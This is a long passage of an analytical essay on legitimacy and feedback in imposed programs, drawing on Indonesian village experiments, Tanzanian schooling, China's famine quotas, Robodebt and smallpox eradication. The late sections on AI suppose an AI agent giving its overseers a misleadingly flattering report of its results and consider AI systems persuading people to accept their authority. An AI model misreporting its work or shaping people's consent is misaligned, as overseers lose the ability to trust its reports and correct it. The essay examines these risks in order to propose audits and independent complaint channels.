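More than 2,000 village officials once refused to take part in Indonesia's national cash-aid program, after residents protested that the wrong families were getting the money. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the government to test other ways of choosing recipients in 640 neighborhoods. The chosen households would each receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a laborer's daily wage. The researchers assigned each neighborhood at random to one of three methods:

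- Officials used a proxy means test, the kind of scoring formula studied in Bangladesh and Malawi, based on 49 facts about each household.
- Residents held a meeting to rank every household. A facilitator hung a string across the room and added name cards one at a time, asking which households were better off.
- Residents held the same meeting, but officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom of the ranking and made the final choice from its scores.

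| | Formula | Meeting | Meeting, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households misjudged | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighborhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Poor households a resident would add to the list | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A household counts as misjudged if the method wrongly classified it as spending above or below roughly $2 per person per day. The gap in satisfaction is much clearer than the three-point gap in accuracy, which is barely larger than chance would produce, with most of the extra errors involving households near the cutoff.

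The meetings may have won more support because they produced better lists by the residents' own standards. Residents considered a widowed household poorer than another household with the same spending, and their rankings more closely matched how poor each family said it felt. Some of the apparent errors in the meetings' lists therefore arose because residents defined poverty differently from the government.

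Another part of the experiment suggests that the procedure mattered too. In half of the neighborhoods with meetings, only a few people chosen by the neighborhood head could attend. About 18% of households took part there, compared with 48% where everyone was welcome, but residents were just as satisfied. Alatas and colleagues think knowing that a local process had taken place probably raised satisfaction, though they don't rule out that the lists themselves did.

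Acceptance can therefore be easy to win, which is a reason to be careful about what it means. The local leaders did not abuse their position here, and their relatives were less likely to receive money after a meeting than under the formula. But satisfaction alone would not have revealed that most residents had no say.

Ordinary residents were about as dissatisfied under the combined method as under the formula alone, and the combined method was no more accurate than the meetings. A government that consults people and then uses a formula to overrule them may lose much of the goodwill that consulting them would have earned.

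### Voting for a road

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, came closer to changing the procedure while keeping the decision the same. Each of 49 Indonesian villages was about to propose two small construction projects for funding, one from the whole village and one from its women. Olken randomly assigned some villages to choose the projects at the usual meetings and others to choose them by vote. In both groups, the options came from smaller meetings in each hamlet.

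About 48 people attended a typical meeting, in villages with an average population of 2,200. An average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, took part in each vote. Yet villages that voted chose the same kinds of general project, such as roads and irrigation, as villages that held meetings.

People in the voting villages were much more satisfied with the choice and thought it was fairer. More of them said they would contribute labor or materials. These differences remained when Olken compared people whose villages had chosen similar projects that matched their own preferences equally well.

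The vote did send the women's projects to poorer parts of the village more often. Oddly, it also moved the kinds of project chosen closer to what village leaders preferred, perhaps because leaders had more influence over proposals from those areas.

The second round of interviews took place before anyone knew which projects would get money, and only 12 of the 49 general projects got it. The study therefore measures how people felt about the choice of a project rather than a finished road. People who said they would help dig a ditch also might not have done it. And both groups of villages were choosing among their own proposals, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a plan from the capital.

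### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, made that comparison in a laboratory, where 276 Brown University students played a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points a player earns. When a fine applies, it penalizes players who defect against someone who cooperates.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
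|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| You defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| You defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting always earns more, though both players would be better off if both cooperated. With the fine, cooperating earns slightly more if the other player cooperates too, but it is still risky because a player who cooperates alone gets only 10 points. A player who cares only about points should cooperate only if the other player is at least 94% likely to cooperate.

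After ten rounds, groups of four voted on whether to introduce the fine. A computer then decided at random whether to count their votes or to ignore them and make the choice itself, and it told the players which it had done. This is how many players cooperated in the next round when there was a fine:

| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Players who voted for it | 82% | 58% |
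| Players who voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row overstates the effect of voting because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, who were more cooperative anyway. Comparing people who voted the same way removes this bias. With that correction, the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 points when the computer did.

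Dal Bó and colleagues tested and rejected another explanation for the result, that players felt safer cooperating because they had learned from a successful vote that others in their group wanted the fine.

At first, the whole effect came from people who had voted for the fine. Opponents cooperated no more when they had lost a vote than when a computer had overruled everyone. They cooperated more in some later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters. Only 17 opponents were in groups that chose the fine, so their figure is rough. Still, an authority most needs the people who voted the other way to accept it, and there is little sign in this experiment that voting wins them over directly.

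The effect may also depend on the task. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirmed the effect in the original data using a different method. But it found no effect in a new experiment where people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort.

All three experiments had small stakes: a $3 payment, a proposed road or well, and about $25 in earnings for half an hour of play. None of the participants risked losing a home. When the result could ruin them, people might care less about a fair procedure, or they might care more about having a say. It would be unethical to settle this by forcing villages to move and randomly choosing which ones vote first.

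### How Tanzania's schools taught acceptance

A government that controls schools can use them to build acceptance over many years. Tanzania had more than 120 ethnic groups at independence, and President Nyerere wanted them to think of themselves as one nation. While his government was moving families into planned villages, it took over the schools and added Political Education as a subject from fourth grade. The lessons put the nation and the state ahead of ethnic loyalties.

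*State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) examines what became of the children. It uses surveys from 2005 and 2008, covering 849 people in 52 districts, to compare two age groups. People born between 1960 and 1971 were young enough to take the new lessons under the village policy of 1970 to 1981, and those born between 1948 and 1959 were too old.

The researchers used difference-in-differences to test whether the gap between younger and older people was larger in districts where more of the rural population lived in official villages. This share averaged 95%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 8 percentage points. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in villagization affected the younger group. Results are in standard deviations of people's answers, except for joining with others.

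| Attitude or action | Effect | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies with Tanzania more than with an ethnic group | +0.23 | No |
| Wants citizens to respect authority more, rather than question leaders more | +0.17 | No |
| Thinks the government should care for people like a parent | +0.23 | No |
| Approves of one-party rule | +0.10 | Yes |
| Joined with others to raise an issue in the past year | −5.1 percentage points | Yes |
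| Trusts people from other ethnic groups | −0.14 | Yes |

The younger group had come to identify more with the nation and to defer more to the state. Carlitz and colleagues also conclude that the policy raised approval of one-party rule and lowered demand for accountability. The evidence about one-party rule is weak. The conclusion about accountability rests mainly on the question about respecting authority, since the fall in collective action could be due to chance.

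An effect of 0.23 standard deviations is about a fifth of a step on the survey's five-step identity scale. Carlitz and colleagues calculate that going from no villagization to complete villagization would move a person from feeling mainly ethnic to feeling mainly Tanzanian. But even the least affected district had 52% of its rural people in official villages, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond their data.

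They attribute the effect to the lessons for several reasons. It showed up among people who had finished primary school but not clearly among those who hadn't. It mostly disappeared for children who started school after the policy ended, though the school buildings remained, so the content of the lessons seems to have mattered more than the extra schooling. It was no larger in ethnically mixed districts, which counts against the idea that children simply became friends across ethnic lines. Gratitude for prosperity can't explain it either, because the affected group was, if anything, poorer.

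The curriculum was national, so children in less villagized districts took the lessons too. The study shows that villagization made the lessons more effective, perhaps by weakening the chiefs and elders who might have taught children something else. An earlier thesis by Osafo-Kwaako, one of the study's researchers, found stronger ethnic identity and less support for one-party rule in villagized areas, but it left out the age group that had experienced both the villages and the lessons. Moving people into villages without teaching their children the curriculum may have had the opposite effect, or the results may depend heavily on which ages a researcher compares.

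The surveys also have weaknesses. They recorded where people lived as adults, not where they went to school, though Carlitz and colleagues estimate that selective migration could explain at most 36% of the effect on identity. 59% of respondents thought the government had sent the interviewer, which gave them good reason to sound loyal. The researchers still found the effect on identity after adjusting for this belief.

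### Can acceptance prove a right to rule?

If these results are right, Tanzania's government became more legitimate in the descriptive sense partly by teaching children to accept it. This may have had real benefits, since Tanzania has had very little internal conflict for such a diverse country, and a shared identity may be one reason. But the government could not cite acceptance it had helped to teach as proof that it had been entitled to move the children's families.

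The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that if a power itself produces people's acceptance of its justification, that acceptance doesn't count in its favor. Applied strictly, this rule would discount people's acceptance of almost any government, since most democracies also teach children in school to value democracy. We need some way to distinguish education that informs people's judgment from education that replaces it.

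A person's approval of a government is good evidence that it treats people well only if they would be much less likely to approve of one that treated them badly. Suppose 90% of people approve of a government that treats them well and 40% approve of one that treats them badly. An outsider who thinks the two kinds of government equally likely, and then hears one randomly chosen person approve, should put the chance of good treatment at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. If schooling raises the two approval rates to 95% and 90%, approval becomes more common but almost worthless as evidence, because hearing it should move the outsider only from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%.

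The outsider would still learn something from disapproval. 5% of people would disapprove of the good government and 10% of the bad one, so hearing one person disapprove should raise the outsider's estimate of the probability of bad treatment from 50% to 67%.

On this account, a school makes its pupils' approval of the government uninformative if it teaches them to approve however the government behaves. Teaching them to love their country does not do this by itself, and a curriculum that taught national pride along with how to challenge an official might leave their approval quite informative. Tanzania's lessons, however, seem to have made people less inclined to question leaders, which is the kind of change that would make approval uninformative.

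Approval can be evidence of good treatment, but it can also be a form of consent, which may confer a right to decide. Very few Tanzanians joined the villages while adults could still refuse, and no school had prepared those adults to agree. Their reluctance is better evidence about consent to the move than anything their children told a survey 30 years later, though it doesn't show that the children are wrong to value what came afterwards.

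### A benevolent AI system that nobody authorized

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies the descriptive sense of legitimacy to AI. It distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right goals safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who had the right to set those goals and whether the people living under the system accept that authority. Even a perfectly benevolent AI system could therefore cause a political crisis.

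Abiri's main example is social media. The platforms gave far more people a way to publish and organize, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Abiri argues that such a body can make the company's use of its power look fairer, but can't justify the company having that power.

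The example is less clear-cut than Abiri suggests. Many critics thought the platforms were causing harm and also lacked authority, so we don't know how much anger would have remained if the platforms had worked well.

Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Institutions that people already recognize should make the important rules for AI. They should explain the rules in forms that local people find credible. Anyone affected by a decision should be able to challenge it before an impartial reviewer who can correct it.

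These principles would probably help an AI system win acceptance, but the first two could help a bad system just as much as a good one. A trusted ministry could adopt a harmful system and explain it in familiar language. The right to challenge decisions, by contrast, can expose mistakes and change what the system does, so it would improve the case for the system's authority even if nobody's opinion of the system changed.

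### Consent that the system can shape

Tanzania's government needed textbooks, teachers and years of lessons to change what people believed about it, whereas an AI system could discuss its own authority with every resident individually.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

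The participants had agreed to take part in a study. Outside a study, many people would ignore a chatbot that brought up politics. They would find it harder to ignore a system that also handled their benefits or their water supply.

Persuasion can strengthen consent. A farmer who accepts an irrigation plan because an AI system has explained it correctly consents more meaningfully than one who signs without reading. But a rule against lying would not be enough to protect consent, because a system can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. A ban on personalized arguments would also miss most of the persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

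One option is to rely on consent that people gave before the system could influence them. For example, a region might vote on an AI water manager before anyone switched it on. Those voters would know little about living with the system, and their consent would become less relevant as conditions changed and children who had not voted grew up. Setting a date for the consent to expire would help, but by the second vote the system would have had years to influence the voters.

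A government could also test how much of the approval comes from the AI system's persuasion. It could divide villages at random into two groups and have the system manage the water in both. In one group, the system could discuss its own performance. In the other it couldn't, and residents would get the same records from an independent auditor. If 85% of people approve in the first group and 60% in the second, the 25-point gap probably reflects the system's influence, and the 60% is the better guide to what people think of the results. The test would work only if the system couldn't win approval in other ways, such as by favoring villages with influential residents. It would also miss any influence that had spread through the whole country before the test began.

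A third kind of evidence is whether residents have ever voted down one of the system's proposals and had the system comply. If they have, their approval of its other proposals means more. A system could win every vote because its proposals are excellent or because it is very good at winning votes.

Even sincere, well-informed consent would rarely be unanimous. If 60% of a region's voters choose the AI water manager, the other 40% must live under it too, since they share the same rivers and pipes. Elected governments have the same problem, which they partly address by letting the losers try again at the next election. The same remedy would work here only if the next vote could remove the system, which requires someone to keep the skills and equipment to manage the water without it.

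## Feedback: why failing programs were not stopped

Voters, presidents and aid donors can remove a failing system only if they find out that it is failing. Feedback is information about a program's results that reaches someone who can change the program. It fails if nobody notices the damage, if those who notice keep quiet, or if the person in charge hears about it and carries on.

Keeping quiet about failure is often safer than reporting it. Suppose a government promotes officials who report large harvests. A village leader who brought in 100 tons reports 110, and officials at the county, prefecture and province each add another 10% so as not to look worse than their neighbors. An official who reported honestly would look like the only one who had failed. By the time the report reaches the capital, the harvest has grown to 146 tons (100 × 1.1⁴).

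Newspapers, unions and churches can correct such figures, which is one reason Scott counted a weak civil society among his conditions for disaster. People also have to be willing to complain, and Tanzania's school lessons seem to have lowered the demand for accountability. Even when officials learn that a program is failing, they can change what counts as success. Tanzania's government had promised better farming, but it could instead report how many millions of people lived in its villages.

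### Fixed grain quotas in China

The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. By then the state took grain from the countryside every autumn to feed the cities, pay for imports and fill its reserves, and communal kitchens served what was left. Peasants were not allowed to store grain, trade it or move somewhere that had more, so only the state could correct the error if it took too much.

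In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue that the way the government set its grain quotas caused a large share of the deaths. Officials predicted each region's harvest from earlier ones and fixed its quota in advance, aiming to take everything above what residents needed for food and seed. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the predictions relied on figures at least two years old, and the quota stayed the same if the crop failed.

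In this invented example, two regions have the same number of people, and the government means to leave each of them 70 tons.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 80 |
| Quota | 30 | 10 |
| Planned to keep | 70 | 70 |
| Actual harvest, 30% lower | 70 | 56 |
| Left after the quota | 40 | 46 |

Region A grows more food than Region B but ends up hungrier. A 30% fall in the harvest reduces Region A's food by 30 tons and Region B's by 24. Since neither quota changes, each region's whole loss comes out of what its people eat.

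Suppose each region needs 42 tons to avoid starvation. Together they have 86 tons and need only 84, yet people in Region A starve. A government that knew the actual harvests could have collected the same 40 tons by taking 27 from A and 13 from B, which would have left 43 in each region.

The real famine had the same pattern. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give each person about 2,300 calories a day. They estimate that an average of about 800 would have prevented mass deaths, since the population included small children and the elderly, who need less food. Official records could be wrong, but the government would have had to take 73% of the harvest, instead of the recorded 24%, to reduce the average to 800. So some places must have had far less food than others.

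Provinces that grew more grain per person had about the same death rates as other provinces in ordinary years, but higher death rates during the famine. Officials had falsified harvest figures, so the researchers estimated each harvest from weather, soil, amount of land and rural population. They also checked the pattern across counties using the 1990 census, which shows how many people born in each year were still alive. Counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors born around the famine.

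Deaths rose with the gap between the harvest the government would have expected and the one it probably got. From this relationship, Meng and colleagues calculate that rigid quotas account for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. This estimate is rough and can't separate the effect of taking too much grain from the effect of sending relief too late.

The central government later blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests. Many had, and this raised the quotas. If Region A's officials had promised 110 tons, its quota would have been 40 and its people would have kept only 30. But exaggeration does not easily explain why the most productive places suffered most, unless officials there also exaggerated more. By most available measures, productive provinces had, if anything, pursued the Great Leap's policies less zealously. Exaggeration and inflexible quotas probably made each other deadlier,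 because a quota based on an inflated forecast does less harm if somebody can lower it after the harvest.

The system was rigid partly because the reports were unreliable. Local leaders who wanted to keep grain for their villages understated the harvest, and those who wanted promotion overstated it. Leaders had less reason to lie if their reports couldn't change that year's quota, but then an honest report of a ruined crop couldn't lower it.

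In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao had him dismissed, and that autumn the government took a larger share of a smaller harvest. Some leaders doubted that harvests had fallen, or blamed any fall on lax enforcement of collective farming. If lax enforcement was to blame, news of failure was a reason to enforce collective farming more strictly. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after the deadliest months.

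After the famine, the government kept the quota system but took much less grain, about 10% of the harvest by 1965. China's output per person later fell by 5% to 10% several times without causing a famine. Officials may not have predicted harvests any better, but their mistakes now left people with enough to eat.

### Whether a free press and elections prevent famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. Reporters tell the government where people are going hungry, and ministers who want to win the next election have a reason to send food. Sen noted that at the height of China's famine, the country's leaders believed they had 100 million more tons of grain than they did. India had a terrible famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, but none on that scale after independence, despite some very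 poor harvests.

Research on Indian states supports part of this. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, found that after a bad harvest, governments gave out more food in states where more people read newspapers. This could be because richer or better-run states have both more readers and better relief, though Besley and Burgess tried to adjust for such differences.

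Critics of Sen's claim that functioning democracies do not have famines point to Malawi in 2002, where hunger killed between several hundred and a few thousand people under an elected government. Sen's defenders can reply that Malawi's democracy was not functioning well, or that too few people died for the crisis to count as a famine. Both replies have some merit, but using them to dismiss every counterexample would make the claim true by definition. China has also avoided famine since 1961 without elections or a free press.

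Sen recognized that the claim covers only sudden disasters. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's death rate in normal times was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its whole famine. Those deaths came from ongoing malnutrition and disease, which a free press is much worse at exposing than a new disaster because they rarely make headlines.

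### Why well-funded aid agencies also failed to learn

The anthropologist James Ferguson argued in *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) that aid agencies can overlook obvious facts, even though they have educated staff and evaluation offices and cannot jail their critics. The book studies a rural development project in the mountains of Lesotho that the World Bank and Canada's aid agency funded from 1975.

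Men from Lesotho had been working in South African mines for generations, but the World Bank had described the country as one of subsistence farmers barely touched by the modern economy. Ferguson reports that wages from South Africa provided about 70% of rural household income and crops about 6%. A project to improve farming could therefore do little about poverty even if it worked perfectly.

The livestock project didn't work well either. Planners wanted villagers to keep fewer and better cattle and sell more of them. But a miner's relatives could ask him for cash much more easily than they could ask him to sell a cow, so cattle were a good way to save for old age. When the project fenced off grazing land for a few selected farmers, others cut the fence and stole the gates.

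Anyone could have learned about the mines by asking, but Ferguson argues that an aid agency has little use for the answer. It can supply roads, seed and advice, but it can't change South Africa's labor laws, so its reports tend to describe poverty as a shortage of the things it can supply. Staff can produce such reports without lying, just by leaving out problems the agency can't address.

The project did leave a road and a new district center, which helped the government control an area where it had little support. As the farming work faltered, the project's managers put more emphasis on decentralizing government, where they could more plausibly claim progress. Ferguson studied one project in an unusual country, so the book can't show how common this is, but good intentions, money and regular evaluation did not keep this project from failing.

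The political scientist Dan Honig tested one possible remedy, letting field staff act on what they see. For *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), he collected success ratings for more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. Some agencies let their field staff adapt a project when conditions changed, while others controlled projects more tightly from headquarters.

All the agencies tended to do worse in unstable countries, but the decline was smaller for those that gave staff more discretion. Discretion also helped more when results were hard to count. An adviser trying to improve a health ministry can meet a target for training sessions without improving the ministry. Headquarters can check fairly easily whether a road was built or HIV drugs were supplied, and Honig found that tight control could work as well or better for such projects.

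Most of the ratings came from the agencies themselves, which is a problem for a study of whether agencies learn the truth. Honig mainly compared projects within each agency, so an agency that always graded itself generously would not distort the results, but one that was more generous in dangerous places, where outsiders rarely visit, could. The agencies also differed in ways other than discretion, which was not randomly assigned. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a field officer who can change a failing project does not first have to persuade several levels of managers that it is failing.

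### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that the same problems can affect an automated program in a rich democracy. The scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had understated their earnings.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and the tax office had a figure for their yearly pay. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the report was right, and anyone who couldn't got a bill.

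Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and correctly claims benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. The system averages her income over the whole year, gets A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she failed to report that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. She might need payslips from years earlier to prove otherwise, because the scheme checked income as far back as 2010.

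Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary. Before Robodebt, officials averaged incomes only occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the result was about right. The new system made averaging routine and left the person to find the mistakes.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

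The government received warnings about the scheme for five years. Two departments shared responsibility for it. Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and Social Services was in charge of welfare law. The table draws on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services' own analysis finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from debts worked out by hand | Kept developing the plan |
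| January 2015 | Social Services says the plan needs a new law | Removed the mention of averaging from the proposal |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in a trial don't respond | Drafted a briefing for the department's head, then held it back |
| January 2017 | A compliance officer emails the department's head about problems with the scheme | Did not address the concerns |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is unlawful in one person's case | Neither appealed nor changed the rule |
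| August 2018 | A law firm sends draft advice on whether averaging is lawful | Left the draft unfinished |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that the debts have no proper legal basis | Stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

The 2014 analysis should have been enough for officials to see that the debts were wrong, without better data or a cleverer system. But ministers wanted savings, the budget already counted on them, and staff knew that bad news would be unwelcome. The government expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion. It saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including the cost of winding it up.

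Some officials also deceived those who were supposed to check their work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues in Social Services while the proposal was going to Cabinet. It cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Deception explains part of the failure, but many other people avoided asking whether the scheme was legal.

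Australia had the free press and elections that Sen recommended. By January 2017 newspapers were full of complaints about the scheme, yet it continued for almost three more years, and voters reelected the government during that time. A famine frightens a whole country, but these debts were charged to people whom ministers were publicly linking with fraud, although there was very little actual fraud. One minister responded to the criticism in part by using the media to single out recipients who complained.

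Court challenges finally forced the government to act. In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, but the case led it to seek the legal advice it had put off for years. The government closed the scheme in June 2020, canceled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected on them. A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022.

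### When an AI system reports on its own work

An AI system that writes its own progress reports is much like the village leader reporting a harvest. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to invent a better way of training AI models. The best human method raises a model's test score by 20 points, and the agent's raises it by 3. If the agent reports "a clear improvement" and leaves out the human result, the report is true, but a manager could think the agent had succeeded.

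The agent can't lose a promotion for reporting failure, but its training might have a similar effect. If people give higher ratings to reports of success, a system trained on those ratings may learn to report success whether or not the work succeeded.

The company could catch the exaggeration by running its own test of the agent's method against the human one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that many evaluations of AI agents use tasks like this, where success is easy to verify. A system that reorganized a region's farms would be harder to check, because its overseers would not know what the harvest would have been otherwise and might also depend on the system for the harvest figures.

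### What would make error reports reach an AI system's overseers

A capable AI system could solve the problem of slow information. China's officials needed a year to estimate a harvest, but an AI system could do it from satellite images in days and lower the quotas before anyone went hungry. It would help much less if the people in charge did not want to hear that the harvest had failed.

The most basic safeguard is to have someone else measure the results. A small sample can be enough. If 5% of a system's decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). For Robodebt, checking two averaged debts by hand would almost certainly have been enough. A second AI system could check far more decisions, but it might make the same mistakes as the first if the two had similar training.

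People also need a way to complain that bypasses the system they are complaining about. Suppose one AI system manages a region's water, answers residents' calls and summarizes the calls for a minister. It could accidentally hide a serious fault by leaving 40 unusual complaints out of a summary of 10,000 calls. An independent office could receive the original complaints and visit a few randomly chosen callers. It should also visit some people who never called, since those worst affected may have given up or have no phone.

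The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended several measures of this kind. It wanted people to have a clear way to get automated decisions reviewed, the rules behind those decisions to be open to outside experts, and a public body to audit them. It also wanted frontline staff to have better ways to report problems, and senior officials to hear about important tribunal rulings. Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, reports that the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

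These measures would make errors harder to miss, but Human Services knew about the errors before the scheme began, and no rule forced it to act. A government could decide in advance that if an independent sample finds more than, say, 5% of bills to be wrong, billing stops until an outside body allows it to restart. Such a rule would have required Robodebt's supporters to prove that the scheme should continue, instead of leaving critics to prove that it should end.

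Stopping a program can also do harm. A pause in debt collection costs a government little, but a pause in pumping water could kill people, and a false alarm would then do more harm than many of the errors the alarm was meant to catch. For services like water, the rule should be to switch to a simpler, recently tested backup. Honig's results also suggest letting local staff trigger the switch in their own district, because a compliance officer who can see that the bills are wrong may never persuade the head of her department.

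Overseers must also have a reason to look for errors. Robodebt's ministers had a reason not to, because they had promised savings that depended on the scheme continuing. Ministers in the United Arab Emirates, whose reviews reward fast adoption of AI, have a similar reason not to look closely at how well it works. The reviews could also credit them for finding and correcting errors, but someone outside the ministry would have to count the errors they missed.

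## Imposed programs that worked and local programs that failed

Despite many failures, outsiders have sometimes helped people by intervening. Smallpox was killing about 2 million people a year in 1967, and an international program that its patients had no part in designing ended the disease in less than 11 years. Programs that put local people in charge have also failed at times, and some did little for the poorest of those people.

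Famous successes can't show how often imposed programs work, but they can show whether the successes had anything that the failures lacked.

### Smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. A vaccine had existed since about 1800, but vaccinations often failed in hot climates. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to eradicate the disease, and the plan was for each country to vaccinate 80% of its people. Until 1967 the main measure of progress was the number of vaccinations, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO's official history. A team could report many vaccinations without reaching the villages where people were ill.

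*Eradicating Smallpox* (Rosenberg, Ahmad and Weintraub, 2022) describes how a shortage of vaccine led to a better method. William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, was running low on vaccine because shipments were late. He sent runners to every village to look for cases and vaccinated the people in and around each infected house. He used the remaining doses in trading areas, where the disease was likely to spread next. Within three weeks the outbreaks were shrinking.

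Vaccinating the people around each case worked because smallpox spread less easily than most experts had thought, mainly through long face-to-face contact with people who already had a visible rash. The vaccine could also prevent symptoms in someone who had just been exposed. Suppose a district of 100,000 people has ten infected households. Vaccinating 80% of the district takes 80,000 doses, but vaccinating the 200 people nearest each household takes 2,000.

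From 1967 the WHO judged the program by the number of cases instead. Its staff soon found that health services were reporting at most one case in 20, and surveys of people with pockmarked faces later suggested the figure was about one in 100. Clinics had little reason to send in long reports that nobody used. A few governments also hid outbreaks, some because they feared that other countries would restrict trade. But the WHO heard about many of these outbreaks from travelers and embassies, so it did not depend entirely on what those governments reported.

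Finding and containing smallpox outbreaks worked even in very poor countries. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history, reports that 17 of 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of the disease within two years. East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, stopped transmission in August 1970, eight months after it moved resources from mass vaccination to containment, according to another chapter, *Bangladesh*. Refugees returning after the 1971 war brought smallpox back, and the country had to eliminate it again.

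The last natural outbreak of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. International donors had spent $98 million on the eradication campaign and the affected countries $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development. If the campaign had prevented only as many deaths as smallpox caused in 1967, it would have cost about $150 per life saved.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. Animals did not carry it, survivors were immune for life, and anyone could learn to recognize the rash. *Lessons and Benefits* cautions that the campaign can't serve as a template for others. The WHO had tried to eradicate malaria, a goal just as popular and about as easy to measure. It gave up in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide it relied on.

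### Forced vaccination in South Asia

Foege recalled that people stopped refusing the vaccine once smallpox was nearby. But containment could allow fewer refusals than mass vaccination, because a single unvaccinated neighbor could keep an outbreak going. A mass campaign could miss one family in five and still meet its target.

At Pawapuri, a pilgrimage site in India, officials won the religious leader's support and recruited more than 1,000 pilgrims to help, according to The India Forum. Some of the pilgrims gave vaccinations or ran a kitchen. They also kept watch and made sure everyone else submitted to vaccination, so it is hard to say how many people freely agreed.

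Officials sometimes used force. The historian Paul Greenough studied the last smallpox campaigns in South Asia, from 1973 to 1975, and found that American doctors working for the WHO had intimidated local health officials and coerced some villagers. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* describes one of these cases, in which health officials and police went to a tribal family's home in Bihar in 1975 and vaccinated people against their will. It adds that coerced vaccination was not common, even in South Asia.

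Greenough suggested that resentment of forced smallpox vaccination in South Asia may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns. French doctors' treatment of sleeping sickness left similar distrust in Central Africa, but some of their drugs blinded or killed people. Because the smallpox vaccine worked, South Asia would be a good place to test whether force alone causes distrust, by comparing later vaccination rates in villages where officials used force with rates in similar villages where they didn't.

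### Seeds that farmers could try

In the 1960s, researchers at two international centers in the Philippines and Mexico released new varieties of rice and wheat. Traditional varieties were tall and tended to fall over when farmers used a lot of fertilizer. The new ones were shorter and stiffer, so they could hold up more grain. The spread of these varieties and later ones like them is called the Green Revolution.

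Foreign scientists and donors decided what to breed, and the United States probably supported the work partly because it feared rural revolutions. Farmers still chose their own crops, though. A farmer who doubted the new wheat could sow one field with it, compare the harvest with that of the old wheat, and switch back the next year. Farmers also sold or gave many of the seeds to one another. By 1978 the new wheat covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

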